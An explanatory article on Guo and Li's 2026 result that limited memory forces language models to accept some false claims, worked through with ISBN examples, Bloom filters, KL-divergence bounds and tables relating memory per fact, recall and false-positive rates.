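# Why a language model with limited memory cannot reject every false claim: the cost of a zero false-positive rate

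## The problem: telling facts from plausible falsehoods with limited memory

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and store what they learn in a fixed set of numbers called weights. They sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Many hallucinations concern details that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a stranger's birthday or the title of someone's dissertation. A model can get such details right reliably only by memorizing them, and its weights can store only a limited amount of information.

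Suppose someone asks a model without internet access whether the ISBN 978-0-306-40616-4 belongs to a real book. An ISBN, or International Standard Book Number, is the 13-digit number that publishers print on books. Part of the answer follows from rules. The number must begin with 978 or 979, and its last digit is a check digit. The first twelve digits are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3 and added up, and the check digit must bring the total to a multiple of ten. The sum is 96 and the check digit is 4, so this number passes. But the calculation can't show whether a publisher ever gave the number to a book. Dublin Core, a body that maintains standards for describing documents, calls an ISBN "purely a unique key", with no inherent meaning about the book's content.

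Language models have often failed even to give ISBNs valid check digits. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, Schindler describes a tool he wrote to find ISBNs with invalid check digits. He expected mostly typing errors, but the tool also led him to passages that language models had written. A model that got the check digit right could still cite a book that does not exist, and his tool would not detect it.

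Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove a limit on how well any model can handle this second, harder kind of error. As the number of plausible claims grows without bound, a model that never accepts a false claim needs unbounded memory for each fact, unless it rejects every claim, including the true ones.

### Facts, non-facts and two kinds of error

A random fact is a true claim that a model must memorise because it can't be inferred from a pattern. A phone number is the standard example. In Guo and Li's strict mathematical version, every possible set of true claims of a given size is equally likely to be the real one, so nothing about a claim indicates whether it is true.

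ISBNs nearly meet this condition. FlowingData's *Visualizing all the books in the world* explains that agencies hand out the numbers in blocks by prefix. For example, 978-4 goes to Japan, and 978-4-312 to one Japanese publisher. A model could learn which blocks are in use and reject numbers outside them by rule. The memory problem concerns the facts and falsehoods that no such pattern can separate.

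Other errors fall outside this problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Counting the letters gives the correct answer, 1, so a shortage of memory for random facts does not explain the mistake.

The membership test isolates memory by requiring a model to judge, from stored memory alone, whether a given claim is among the known facts. The model first receives the list of facts and forms its memory, which for a language model means training. Later, without access to the list, it must accept or reject one claim at a time. Computer scientists have studied this task for decades because databases and networks often need to check quickly whether an item is on a long list. A filter is a compact data structure that does this with some errors. The best known, the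 Bloom filter of 1970, accepts everything on the list and a small share of what is not on it. A two-sided filter may also reject some items that are on the list.

ISBNs can illustrate these terms with rough numbers. According to beSpacific's *Visualizing all books of the world in ISBN-Space*, the prefix and check-digit rules allow two billion possible ISBNs. The catalogue that FlowingData describes contains almost 100 million books. The table is based on three assumptions: the catalogue is complete, each book has one ISBN, and the model wrongly rejects 1% of the ISBNs that belong to books and wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't.

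| Term | Symbol | Meaning | ISBN example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | size u | All plausible claims that a model might have to judge | 2 billion well-formed numbers |
| Known facts | n | The claims that the model should accept | 100 million numbers of real books |
| Non-facts | u − n | All other claims in the universe | 1.9 billion unused numbers |
| Density | p = n/u | The share of the universe that is known fact | 5% |
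| False-positive rate | ε_N | The share of non-facts that the model accepts | 1%, or 19 million numbers |
| False-negative rate | ε_K | The share of known facts that the model rejects | 1%, or 1 million numbers |

In this setting, a hallucination is a non-fact that the model accepts with confidence, so the false-positive rate is the hallucination rate. The false-negative rate includes both forgetting and refusal. If a model abstains by answering "I don't know" about a real book, it has failed to accept a known fact, and this counts as a rejection.

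At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of accepted numbers that are false depends on the density. The imagined model accepts 99 million real numbers and 19 million unused ones, so about 16% of what it accepts is false. For a model that never learned the prefix and check-digit rules, the universe is all ten trillion 13-digit numbers, and the density falls to one in 100,000. The same 1% rate then lets in about 100 billion non-facts, roughly a thousand for every real book. Guo and Li's theorem concerns sparse universes, meaning those with a density close to zero.

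These counts give every non-fact equal weight. People don't ask about 13-digit numbers at random, so the share of false answers a user sees can be much higher or lower than the share in the whole universe.

### Bits and KL divergence

Memory is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, or three bits. Identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a birthday, as one of 365 days, takes about 8.5 bits.

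Memory per fact is the number of bits of information the weights hold about the set of known facts, divided by n. The total before dividing can be far less than the size of the model's file, because the weights also store grammar, arithmetic and everything else the model has learned.

Suppose a model has room to store only the month of each person's birthday, which takes about 3.6 bits. It can accept every true date, but it will also accept the other 29 or so dates in that month, about 8% of the 364 wrong ones. It could instead store the full date for some people, at 8.5 bits each, and reject every claim about everybody else. It would then accept no false birthdays, but it would reject many true ones.

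The memory needed to reject every wrong date depends on how many dates are possible. If the claims include the year of birth, with a hundred years to choose from, storing an exact date takes about 15 bits instead of 8.5, and this number grows without limit as more dates are added. If the model can accept 8% of wrong dates, it needs only about 3.6 bits, however many dates are possible.

Guo and Li state the general cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

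KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every outcome x that P allows. Let P describe a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and Q a fair one. The divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Someone who watches the bent coin gains, on average, about half a bit of evidence per toss that it is not the fair one.

If we replace the fair coin with one that has tails on both sides, a single heads rules out the two-tailed coin for good. In the formula, Q(heads) is zero, so the fraction's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. Swapping the coins, so that P is the two-tailed coin and Q the bent one, makes the divergence finite, at about 3.3 bits.

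In the memory formula, P is the distribution of the model's answers on known facts, and Q is the distribution of its answers on non-facts. If the model never accepts a non-fact, acceptance has zero probability under Q, like heads on the two-tailed coin, and this zero produces the infinity in the result.

### Why the closed world makes the task easier

Many explanations of hallucination begin with what the training text lacks. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a birthday never appears in the training text, a model has no basis for answering. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, based a proof on facts like this, whose truth cannot be determined from the training data.

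Guo and Li remove that difficulty by assuming a closed world, where every claim outside the known facts counts as false, and a model with perfect data and the best possible training. For ISBNs, this would mean the catalogue is complete and free of errors, the model has seen all of it, and no publisher issues another number afterwards.

In an open world, a model has to consider that a well-formed number missing from the catalogue might belong to a book that came out last month. In a closed world, the right response to anything unfamiliar is always to reject it, so the model only has to recognise what it was taught and never has to guess at truths it has not seen.

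With enough memory, the task would be easy, because the model could store the list and check each claim against it. Any errors that remain under such favorable conditions must therefore come from the shortage of memory, so collecting more text or cleaning it would not fix them.

Kalai and colleagues point out that two degenerate kinds of model never err. One always answers "I don't know", and the other memorises an error-free body of text and reproduces it. Guo and Li show that, when the universe is unboundedly large, a model can avoid accepting any false claim only in the two corresponding ways, by rejecting everything or by having unlimited memory.

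In practice, a model may accept a true claim that was missing from its training text, and the closed-world assumption would wrongly count this as a hallucination. The assumption is meant to isolate one cause of error, and the resulting rates are not estimates of how often a deployed chatbot is wrong.

### Where the result comes from and how far it reaches

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, by Guo and Li, was first released on 31 January 2026 and is in the 2026 programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper connects two mostly separate lines of research. Work on filters counts wrong yes-or-no answers, while language-model training penalises misplaced confidence on a continuous scale. Guo and Li treat both as versions of one problem in rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with how much memory a given level of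 accuracy requires.

Guo and Li conclude that a model with too little memory must make mistakes, and that its optimal strategy is to give high confidence to some non-facts rather than just forget some facts or answer "I don't know" more often. They back the theory with experiments on synthetic data.

A model cannot reject every non-fact and still accept some of the facts if its memory per fact is bounded while the universe of claims grows without limit. This result is narrower than the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A model with modest memory can keep its false-positive rate low, and a model with no memory can reach a rate of exactly zero by rejecting every claim, though it would be useless. In any finite universe, the memory needed to accept some facts with no false positives is also finite.

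The memory limit matters more clearly for dissertation titles than for ISBNs, of which only two billion are possible. Titles have no fixed length or check digit, and there are far too many plausible ones to list. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different plausible title, and none was correct.

The theorem covers patternless facts that a model must judge from a fixed memory, with no outside lookup, and none of the three chatbots searched the web. A model that consults a library catalogue stores the list outside its weights, so the catalogue's memory must also be counted. The theorem also concerns a model that judges claims given to it one at a time, whereas a chatbot that names a dissertation must produce the claim itself.

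## How much memory a given error rate requires

Database engineers faced the trade-off between memory and false acceptances long before language models existed. A program that fetches records from a slow disk or over a network can save time by first checking a small filter in fast memory and skipping the fetch when the filter rejects a record. If the filter accepts a record that isn't there, the program makes one unnecessary fetch and discovers the mistake. *Xor Filters* (Graf and Lemire, 2019) describes this as a common use of filters. Engineers can tolerate many mistakes this minor, and *How to Approximate A Set Without Knowing Its Size In Advance* (Pagh, Segev and Wieder) gives one in ten as an example of a typical false-positive rate. A language model that answers from its weights alone has no records to check against, so its false acceptances reach the user.

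### How a Bloom filter stores a list

Burton Bloom's 1970 filter consists of a row of bits, all off at the start, and several hash functions. A hash function is a fixed rule that assigns any item a seemingly random position in the row. To add an item, the filter switches on the bits at the positions the hash functions give for it. To test an item, the filter finds its positions with the same hash functions and accepts it only if all the bits there are on.

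Suppose the row has ten bits and the filter uses three hash functions. Adding one ISBN switches on bits 2, 5 and 9, and adding another switches on bits 1, 5 and 7. The filter will always accept both, because nothing switches a bit off. But if the hash functions send an unused number to positions 1, 2 and 9, the filter accepts that number too, because the two real ISBNs have already switched on those bits.

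The false-positive rate depends on how full the row is. If a filter with k hash functions stores n items in m bits, each bit stays off with probability about e^(−kn/m). For a given m and n, the false-positive rate is lowest when this probability is one half. Each of a non-fact's k bits is then on half the time, and all of them are on with probability 2^(−k). A false-positive rate of ε_N therefore requires k = log₂(1/ε_N) hash functions and m = kn/ln 2 bits. This is about 1.44 × log₂(1/ε_N) bits per item, or 9.6 bits at a rate of 1%.

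### The bound of 1978 and the filters that approach it

*Exact and Approximate Membership Testers* (Carter et al., 1978) compares how much memory two kinds of tester need to represent a set. An exact tester judges every item correctly, while an approximate tester accepts every item in the set and a small fraction ε_N of all other items. The paper's lower bound for an approximate tester is log₂(1/ε_N) bits per item in the set.

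The number comes from counting how many memory states the filter needs. With a false-positive rate of 1% in a sparse universe, each state accepts about 1% of all claims. A state can represent a list correctly only if it accepts every item on the list. Each item on a random list has about a 1% chance of being accepted, so one state works for only about 0.01ⁿ of all possible lists of n items. Covering every list therefore takes at least 100ⁿ states, and telling them apart takes n × log₂ 100 bits, or 6.64 bits per item.

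An exact list of the 100 million real ISBNs among the ten trillion 13-digit numbers takes about 18 bits per ISBN, or 226 megabytes in total. A Bloom filter with a 1% false-positive rate takes 120 megabytes, and the lower bound at that rate is 83 megabytes, or 6.64 bits per ISBN. This bound applies when real ISBNs are a tiny fraction of the possible numbers, as they are here. Among the two billion well-formed ISBNs, about one in 20 is real, so an exact list takes only 5.7 bits per ISBN, which is less than the bound.

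Carter and colleagues also described a method that gets closer to the bound. A hash function maps every item to a whole number between 1 and n/ε_N, and the filter stores the resulting set of numbers exactly. At an error rate of 1%, there are 100 possible numbers for each item on the list. The list therefore occupies at most 1% of the numbers, and a non-fact lands on an occupied one at most 1% of the time. Storing the set compactly takes about 8.1 bits per item, regardless of the size of the original universe.

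According to Pagh and colleagues, Dietzfelbinger and Pagh reduced the overhead per item in 2008 to an amount that approaches zero as the list grows, and Porat independently did the same with faster lookups. Graf and Lemire found no earlier practical test of the 2008 approach and developed an efficient version, the xor filter.

These compact filters need the whole list in advance. *A lower bound for dynamic approximate membership data structures* (Lovett and Porat, 2010) proved that a filter that receives its items one at a time can't reach the 1978 bound. *Space Lower Bounds for Dynamic Filters and Value-Dynamic Retrieval* (Kuszmaul and Walzer, 2024) showed that a filter that allows insertions and deletions needs at least some constant number of extra bits per item, whatever its allowed error rate. A language model with frozen weights resembles a filter built once from a complete list, which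 is the case Guo and Li study.

### Memory as information about the facts

Guo and Li generalise the filter to a membership tester, which has two procedures. Initialisation turns the set of known facts, K, into a memory state, W, which for a language model is its weights. The query procedure takes W and one claim and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. A filter is the special case that returns only 0 or 1. The two procedures may share random numbers, for example to choose a hash function. These numbers carry no information about the facts and don't count as memory.

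A model's memory for a set of known facts K is the mutual information between K and the model's weights W, written I(W; K). This is the number of bits by which knowing W reduces the uncertainty about K. Learning the month of a birthday, for example, reduces the uncertainty about the date from 8.5 bits to about 4.9, so the month carries 3.6 bits of information about the date. Before anyone looks at the weights, every set of n claims is equally likely to be K. The weights reduce this uncertainty by making some sets more likely than others or ruling them out.

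This way of counting bits works for any model, however its weights encode the facts. The information in W about K can't exceed the number of bits it takes to store W, so any minimum for that information is also a minimum for storage.

### Why the facts can be random

A real model judges some claims more accurately than others. It may judge Japanese ISBNs well and Brazilian ones badly, for example. A proof that accounted for such differences would be hard to write, so Guo and Li shuffle the claims to avoid having to.

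We can randomly relabel the claims before any tester receives them, so that claim 4,082 might reach it as claim 17, and use the same relabelling during initialisation and at every query. If all fact sets of size n are equally likely, they remain equally likely after relabelling, so the average error rates stay the same. The memory also stays the same. But the relabelling randomises which claims the tester handles well or badly, so its chance of accepting a claim now depends only on whether the claim is a fact.

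If a tester that treats some facts or some non-facts differently from others could beat the bound, its shuffled version would beat it too. So it is enough to prove the bound for testers that treat all facts alike and all non-facts alike. The result also covers testers that guarantee their error rates for every possible fact set, because they meet those rates on average too.

A tester can still do better on a particular list. The rule "accept the numbers from 1 to 100 million" takes almost no memory and makes no errors if the facts are exactly those numbers, but it makes many errors on nearly every other list of that length.

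### Deriving the lower bound

Let X_i be 1 if claim i is a known fact and 0 if it isn't, and let X̂_i be the model's answer to that claim. After the shuffle, the model's answers follow the probability distribution μ_K on facts and μ_N on non-facts.

Suppose someone puts all u claims to the model and writes down the answers. The model computes each answer from its weights, the claim and random numbers unrelated to the facts. This computation can lose information about the facts but can't create any, a principle that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. The complete sheet of answers therefore says no more about the facts than the weights do:

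I(W; K) ≥ I(X₁, …, X_u ; X̂₁, …, X̂_u).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the facts before reading the answers, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), the uncertainty about whether one random claim is a fact. If each of the u claims were independently a fact with probability p, the starting uncertainty would be u × h(p). Because the number of facts is fixed at n, the starting uncertainty is slightly smaller, by at most ½ log₂(8n) bits.

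The remaining uncertainty about all the claims together is at most the sum of what remains about each claim given its own answer. Any connection between claims could only reduce it further. Subtracting gives

I(W; K) ≥ u × I(X; X̂) − ½ log₂(8n),

where X is the status of a randomly chosen claim and X̂ is the model's answer to it. The information in u answers is thus at least u times the average per claim, up to a small correction.

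Dividing by n gives the memory per fact. Since u/n is 1/p,

I(W; K)/n ≥ I(X; X̂)/p − log₂(8n)/(2n).

This inequality holds for any finite number of claims and facts. The correction is just under 0.05 bits per fact for 100 facts and about 0.00000015 bits per fact for 100 million.

In a sparse universe, where few claims are facts, a single answer carries hardly any information because a random claim is almost certainly false. Suppose one claim in 100,000 is a fact, and the model rejects 20% of the facts and accepts 1% of the non-facts. Its answer to a random claim then carries about 0.000046 bits. There are 100,000 claims for every fact, so the model needs about 4.6 bits of memory per fact.

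The last step is to let the density p go to zero. Guo and Li write the main term as

I(X; X̂)/p = KL(μ_K‖μ_p) + ((1−p)/p) × KL(μ_N‖μ_p),

where μ_p = pμ_K + (1−p)μ_N is the distribution of the model's answers over all claims, facts and non-facts together. As facts become rarer, nearly all claims are non-facts, and μ_p approaches μ_N. The first term on the right then approaches KL(μ_K‖μ_N). The second term contains the divergence between μ_N and a mixture that is almost identical to it. If KL(μ_K‖μ_N) is finite, this divergence shrinks faster than p does, so the second term vanishes even after the division by p. Only KL(μ_K‖μ_N) remains.

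By the rate-distortion theorem, as the number of facts grows and the density goes to zero, the memory per fact is at least the smallest value of KL(μ_K‖μ_N) possible at the permitted error rates. Guo and Li also prove that membership testers can get arbitrarily close to this minimum.

If a model knows nothing about n facts and answers every claim as if it were a non-fact, the chance that its answers look like those of a model that knows the facts is roughly 2^(−n × KL), where KL is the divergence. To produce such answers reliably rather than by chance, the model must store about n × KL bits.

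### The formula for yes-or-no answers

For a model that only accepts or rejects, each distribution comes down to one number. Let a be the probability that the model accepts a fact and b the probability that it accepts a non-fact. The error limits require a to be at least 1 − ε_K and b to be at most ε_N. The divergence grows when a rises and when b falls, so the cheapest model uses up both allowances, with a = 1 − ε_K and b = ε_N. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, is

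(1−ε_K) log₂[(1−ε_K)/ε_N] + ε_K log₂[ε_K/(1−ε_N)].

The formula applies when ε_K and ε_N add up to less than 1. Otherwise the model needs no memory. For example, a model that accepts claims at random 20% of the time has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 80% without storing anything about the facts.

If the model must accept every fact, ε_K is zero and the second term disappears, leaving the 1978 bound of log₂(1/ε_N). The table gives the minimum bits per fact for several combinations of error rates.

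| Non-facts accepted (ε_N) | No facts rejected | 1% of facts rejected | 20% of facts rejected | 50% of facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 3.21 | 1.97 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 6.50 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.79 | 7.25 | 3.98 |

In each column, every tenfold cut in the false-positive rate adds a nearly constant amount of memory: about 3.3 bits per fact if the model accepts every fact, and about 2.7 bits if it may reject a fifth of them. A low rate is therefore feasible, but the memory required grows without limit as ε_N goes to zero.

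Across each row, a model needs less memory if it may reject some facts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a model that may reject 20% of the facts needs 4.60 bits per fact instead of 6.64.

The same 4.60 bits allow a different mix of errors. A model that uses them to accept every fact must also accept about 4.1% of non-facts. With this much memory, a developer can choose either mix or one in between, but can't get the 1% rate without rejecting some facts.

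One way to use the 20% allowance is to pick a fifth of the facts in advance and store only the others in an ideal filter. This takes 80% of 6.64 bits, or about 5.3 bits per fact. The formula gives 4.60, about 0.7 bits less, because the best tester isn't limited to a fifth chosen in advance. Many different choices of the dropped fifth are acceptable, and the tester can use whichever one lets the remaining facts be stored in the fewest bits.

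### A filter that reaches the bound

For yes-or-no answers, Guo and Li show that a filter can come close to the lower bound. They construct one whose memory per fact approaches the bound as the number of facts grows.

The construction uses a finite field, a set of q numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. When q is prime, the numbers run from 0 to q − 1, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by q. The false-positive rate will be 1/q, or about 0.99% when q = 101.

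A hash function turns every claim into a list of m random numbers from the field. The filter stores only y, a list of m numbers that are not all zero. To check a claim, the filter multiplies each number in the claim's list by the corresponding number in y and adds the products. It accepts the claim if the total is zero.

With q = 5, m = 2 and y = (1, 2), a claim that the hash function turns into (3, 1) has a total of 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. Dividing 5 by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, so the filter accepts the claim. A claim that the hash function turns into (4, 1) has a total of 6, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the filter rejects it.

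A non-fact's total is equally likely to be any of the q numbers, so the filter accepts it with probability 1/q. Each fact gives one linear equation requiring its total to be zero, and the builder looks for a y that satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε_K of the n equations.

Whether such a y exists depends on how many candidates there are. A given candidate satisfies each equation with probability 1/q, and the chance that it satisfies enough of them is about 2^(−nD), where D is the value of the two-sided formula. There are q^m − 1 candidates, and if this number is somewhat larger than 2^(nD), at least one will almost certainly work. Guo and Li show that any two candidates succeed or fail independently unless one is a multiple of the other, so the successes don't bunch together. Storing the chosen y takes m × log₂ q bits, which is only slightly more than nD.

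The memory required doesn't depend on the size of the universe, because the filter can compute a claim's hash when someone asks about it and doesn't need to store anything about the claims in advance.

If the filter must accept every fact, the builder can find y with ordinary algebra, because a system with more unknowns than equations, all with zero on the right-hand side, always has a nonzero solution. The search is much harder if the filter may reject some facts. With q = 101 and ε_K = 20%, the formula allows only about 69 unknowns per 100 equations, but 80 of the equations must hold. Algebra can guarantee roughly 69 of them, and the other 11 must hold by chance. The builder must search for a set of roughly 69 equations whose solution also satisfies 11 others, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the length of the list.

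Guo and Li call the construction "not efficient in practice". It also assumes an ideal hash function whose values are perfectly random and take up no memory. The construction shows that this level of efficiency is information-theoretically possible, but gives no reason to think that training a neural network will achieve it.

For testers that return graded confidence scores, Guo and Li prove in another way that the bound is attainable. They imagine a catalogue of randomly generated answer sheets, each with an answer for every possible claim. If the catalogue is long enough, it contains a suitable sheet for every set of facts, so the tester has to remember only the number of the sheet that suits its facts.

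### What the theorem adds to earlier bounds

Parts of this result predate 2026. In *Lossy Dictionaries*, Pagh and Rodler (2001) studied data structures that may leave out items as well as accept false ones. They gave each item a weight and tried to keep as much total weight as possible in a limited space. According to Guo and Li, Pagh and Rodler's lower bound left a gap of an unspecified constant number of bits per item. Even a one-bit gap is large when each item needs only five or six bits in total. The two-sided formula closes the gap by giving an exact value.

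In *Bloom Filters*, Hurley and Waldvogel (2007) had already applied rate-distortion theory to filters for universes with a fixed ratio of claims to facts. Their single error measure counts every wrong answer equally, so in a sparse universe it gives little weight to the errors that matter most to a user. If one claim in 100,000 is a fact, a model that rejects everything is right 99.999% of the time, although it is useless. Guo and Li set separate error limits for facts and non-facts, so a model that rejects every fact has a false-negative rate of 100%, however rare facts are.

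In *ChainedFilter* (2023), Li and colleagues extended the 1978 bound to universes where facts make up a substantial share of the claims. Their result applies to filters that never reject an item on their list. Guo and Li's inequality for finite universes reproduces this result and extends it to filters that can both reject listed items and accept unlisted ones.

The theorem also covers the graded penalties of language-model training, which the earlier bounds on filters did not.

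Guo and Li also prove that when only one pair of answer distributions attains the minimum, every tester whose memory approaches the minimum must give answers that approach that pair. For yes-or-no answers, the pair has exactly the permitted error rates. A tester with the least possible memory for a 1% false-positive rate therefore accepts about 1% of non-facts. Rejecting more non-facts without also rejecting more facts would take more memory.

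## What happens as the false-positive rate goes to zero

Each cut in the false-positive rate costs more memory, and there is always another cut to make. When ε_N is small, the formula for yes-or-no answers comes very close to

(1−ε_K) × log₂(1/ε_N) − h(ε_K)

bits per fact, where h is the uncertainty function from the derivation of the lower bound, applied here to the false-negative rate. The second term doesn't change with ε_N and never exceeds one bit. The first grows by (1−ε_K) × log₂ 10, or (1−ε_K) × 3.32 bits, every time ε_N falls to a tenth of its previous value.

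A model that accepts every fact needs 19.9 bits of memory per fact for a false-positive rate of one in a million and 29.9 bits for one in a billion. Each tenfold cut in the rate adds 3.32 bits per fact, or 1.66 if the model may reject half the facts.

Each tenfold cut in the false-positive rate takes the same amount of memory but prevents fewer errors than the one before. Going from 10% to 1% prevents nine false acceptances per hundred non-facts asked about, while going from 1% to 0.1% prevents fewer than one. Guo and Li call the memory needed to remove the last few errors "prohibitively high". They add that training minimises average loss rather than requiring perfection, so it naturally allows these errors.

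### From very low to exactly zero

Repeated tenfold cuts never bring the false-positive rate to zero. At ε_N = 0, the divergence is infinite for every ε_K below 1, as with the two-tailed coin. A model that accepts no non-facts therefore needs unbounded memory per fact, even if it accepts only one fact in a thousand.

The only exception is ε_K = 1, when the model rejects every claim and needs no memory.

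Guo and Li's theorem concerns a sequence of ever larger universes and only requires the error rates to approach their limits, so it also covers models whose false-positive rate never reaches zero but falls towards it as the universe grows. If a developer wants a model to accept every fact and at most one false claim per fact in the whole universe, the permitted false-positive rate is about n/u. This rate falls as the universe grows, so the memory needed per fact rises without limit. If the developer instead accepts a fixed rate of one in a million, the model needs at most 19.9 bits per fact, however large the universe.

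### Why forgetting and false acceptance have different prices

Never rejecting a true fact takes little extra memory. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a model that rejects none of the facts needs only about 0.15 more bits per fact than one that rejects 1% of them.

The difference comes from how many lists a single memory state can serve. As in the counting argument for the 1978 bound, a state that may accept 1% of all claims can serve about 0.01ⁿ of all lists of n facts. This fraction is about the same whether the universe contains a trillion claims or a trillion trillion, so the number of states needed doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

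A memory state that must never accept a non-fact can be used only for lists of facts that contain every claim it accepts. Suppose each state accepts just one claim. A random list of n facts, drawn from u possible claims, contains that claim with probability n/u, so covering every possible list takes at least u/n states. Telling these states apart takes log₂(u/n) bits. For the 100 million ISBNs among ten trillion 13-digit numbers, that is 16.6 bits to accept a single number with no risk of a false positive. If the number of possible claims grows while the number of facts stays the same, the bits needed to accept even one claim grow without limit.

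Sharing random numbers between initialisation and query doesn't help. Once those numbers are fixed, each memory state still accepts a definite set of claims, so the same counting argument applies.

### The search for a reverse Bloom filter

Programmers have built and used the reverse of a Bloom filter, a small filter that may forget items but never accepts a wrong one. Guo and Li nevertheless conclude that no such "reverse Bloom filter" exists, because the memory needed to correctly reject every non-fact grows without limit as the universe grows.

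*The Opposite of a Bloom Filter* (Hodges, 2012) describes such a filter for a stream of hundreds of thousands of events per second. Events often repeated. The system had to write each distinct event to a datastore at least once an hour, and extra copies did no harm. Hodges's colleague Jeff Smick first used a Bloom filter to detect and drop repeats. But if the filter mistook a new event for a repeat, the system could drop every copy of that event for the whole hour.

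Hodges proposed an array with a fixed number of slots. A hash function assigns each event to a slot, and the program stores the event's identifier there, replacing the previous one. If the two identifiers match, the event is a repeat and the program drops it. If they differ, the program writes the event to the datastore. When two different events share a slot, each replaces the other's identifier, so the program may fail to recognise a repeat and write it to the datastore again, but it never drops a new event.

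The filter can avoid false acceptances because each slot holds a whole identifier. The identifiers in Hodges's stream consisted of a user number and a few other integers. They had a limited length, so the number of possible events was finite even though the stream could run forever. With longer identifiers, the same memory would hold fewer slots and the filter would retain fewer events. Storing a short hash instead of each identifier would save space, but two different events could then have the same slot and the same hash, and the filter would treat them as the same event.

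Brave New Geek's *stream processing and probabilistic methods* calls the design an Inverse Bloom Filter and recommends it for unbounded streams because its memory use is limited. This is compatible with the theorem because the filter limits its memory use by discarding earlier events. Once the stream has contained far more distinct events than the array has slots, the filter has lost most of them. It still worked well for Hodges because copies of an event usually arrived close together, so the filter rarely had to store an event for long. A language model has no such advantage if people may ask about any of its facts at any time.

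Storing whole items can take far more space than a filter. Porat's *An Optimal Bloom Filter Replacement Based on Matrix Solving* (2008) gives the example of 100 million strings averaging 800 bits each. A hash table of these strings needs at least 80 billion bits, while a basic Bloom filter needs 145 million. That is only 1.45 bits per string, which implies that the filter accepts about half of all strings that aren't on the list. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a Bloom filter would need about 960 million bits, still about 80 times less than the table.

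### How much a model can accept with fixed memory

A language model's memory is fixed once training ends, so a developer who wants it to accept fewer false claims may have to let it reject some true ones. Recall is the share of known facts that the model accepts, or 1 − ε_K. Suppose a model has 2 bits per fact, close to what Guo and Li's small models held with one parameter per fact. It can accept every fact if it also accepts a quarter of all non-facts. For lower false-positive rates, solving the two-sided formula for ε_K gives the highest possible recall.

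| False-positive rate | Highest recall with 2 bits per fact | Highest recall with 10 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 13% | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 8.0% | 37% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5.8% | 27% |

With 2 bits of memory per fact and a false-positive rate of one in a million, a model has to reject at least 87% of the facts it was meant to know. With 10 bits per fact and the same false-positive rate, it can accept at most 55% of them. These figures assume that the set of possible claims is unboundedly large.

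A simple inequality shows where recall is heading. Because h(ε_K) is at most one bit, a model with M bits per fact must satisfy

recall ≤ (M + 1) / log₂(1/ε_N).

For any fixed M, the denominator grows without limit as ε_N goes to zero, so recall must go to zero. At very low rates, the extra 1 in the numerator can be dropped, and recall is approximately M/log₂(1/ε_N). For 2 bits and a rate of one in a million, this approximation gives 10%, while the true maximum is 13%. At a rate of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, it gives 0.60%, and the true maximum is 0.62%.

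With fixed memory in an unbounded universe, a model gradually loses facts as its false-positive rate falls, and at zero none remain. This is what the condition "unless it rejects everything" means. The decline is slow because recall depends on the logarithm of the rate. With 2 bits per fact, lowering the false-positive rate from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces recall from 13% to 5.8%.

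### The price of zero in a finite universe

If the universe is finite, the memory needed for zero false positives is also finite. Guo and Li give an inequality for finite universes but don't work out this case. The formula and figures in the rest of this section come from setting ε_N to zero or another chosen value in that inequality. The formula and figures omit the inequality's correction for the fixed number of facts, which is less than 0.001 bits per fact in both examples.

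Before the model answers, the uncertainty about whether a random claim is a fact is h(p), where p is the density n/u. If the model never accepts a non-fact, an acceptance settles the question and leaves no uncertainty. A rejection leaves some, because the claim could be a fact that the model has forgotten. The model rejects a share 1 − p(1−ε_K) of all claims, and among these rejected claims the share of forgotten facts is

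r = pε_K / [1 − p(1−ε_K)].

The information in one answer is therefore h(p) − [1 − p(1−ε_K)] × h(r). Dividing by p gives the memory per fact. When p is small, h(p) is close to p × log₂(e/p), where e is about 2.718, and the result simplifies to

(1−ε_K) × log₂(e·u/n) − ε_K × log₂(1/ε_K).

If the model must accept every fact, the memory requirement reduces to log₂(e·u/n) bits per fact, the same as for an exact list. Pagh and colleagues note that any data structure that represents a set exactly needs at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets in bits, which is n × log₂(u/n) plus an amount proportional to n.

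One way to store the facts in this many bits is to number all the claims, sort the facts by number, and store the gap between each fact and the next. The average gap is u/n. If all gaps were roughly this size, describing one would take about log₂(u/n) bits, and the variation in their sizes adds about 1.44 bits (log₂ e) per gap. Hodges suggests compressing the identifiers in his filter the same way, provided they are close together and can be sorted.

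In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts are 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. There are 26¹⁵ possible strings, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, so writing out one string takes 70.5 bits. Sorting the strings and storing only the gaps between them reduces this to about 58 bits per string. An exact list of all 15,145 strings therefore takes about 880,000 bits, or 110 kilobytes.

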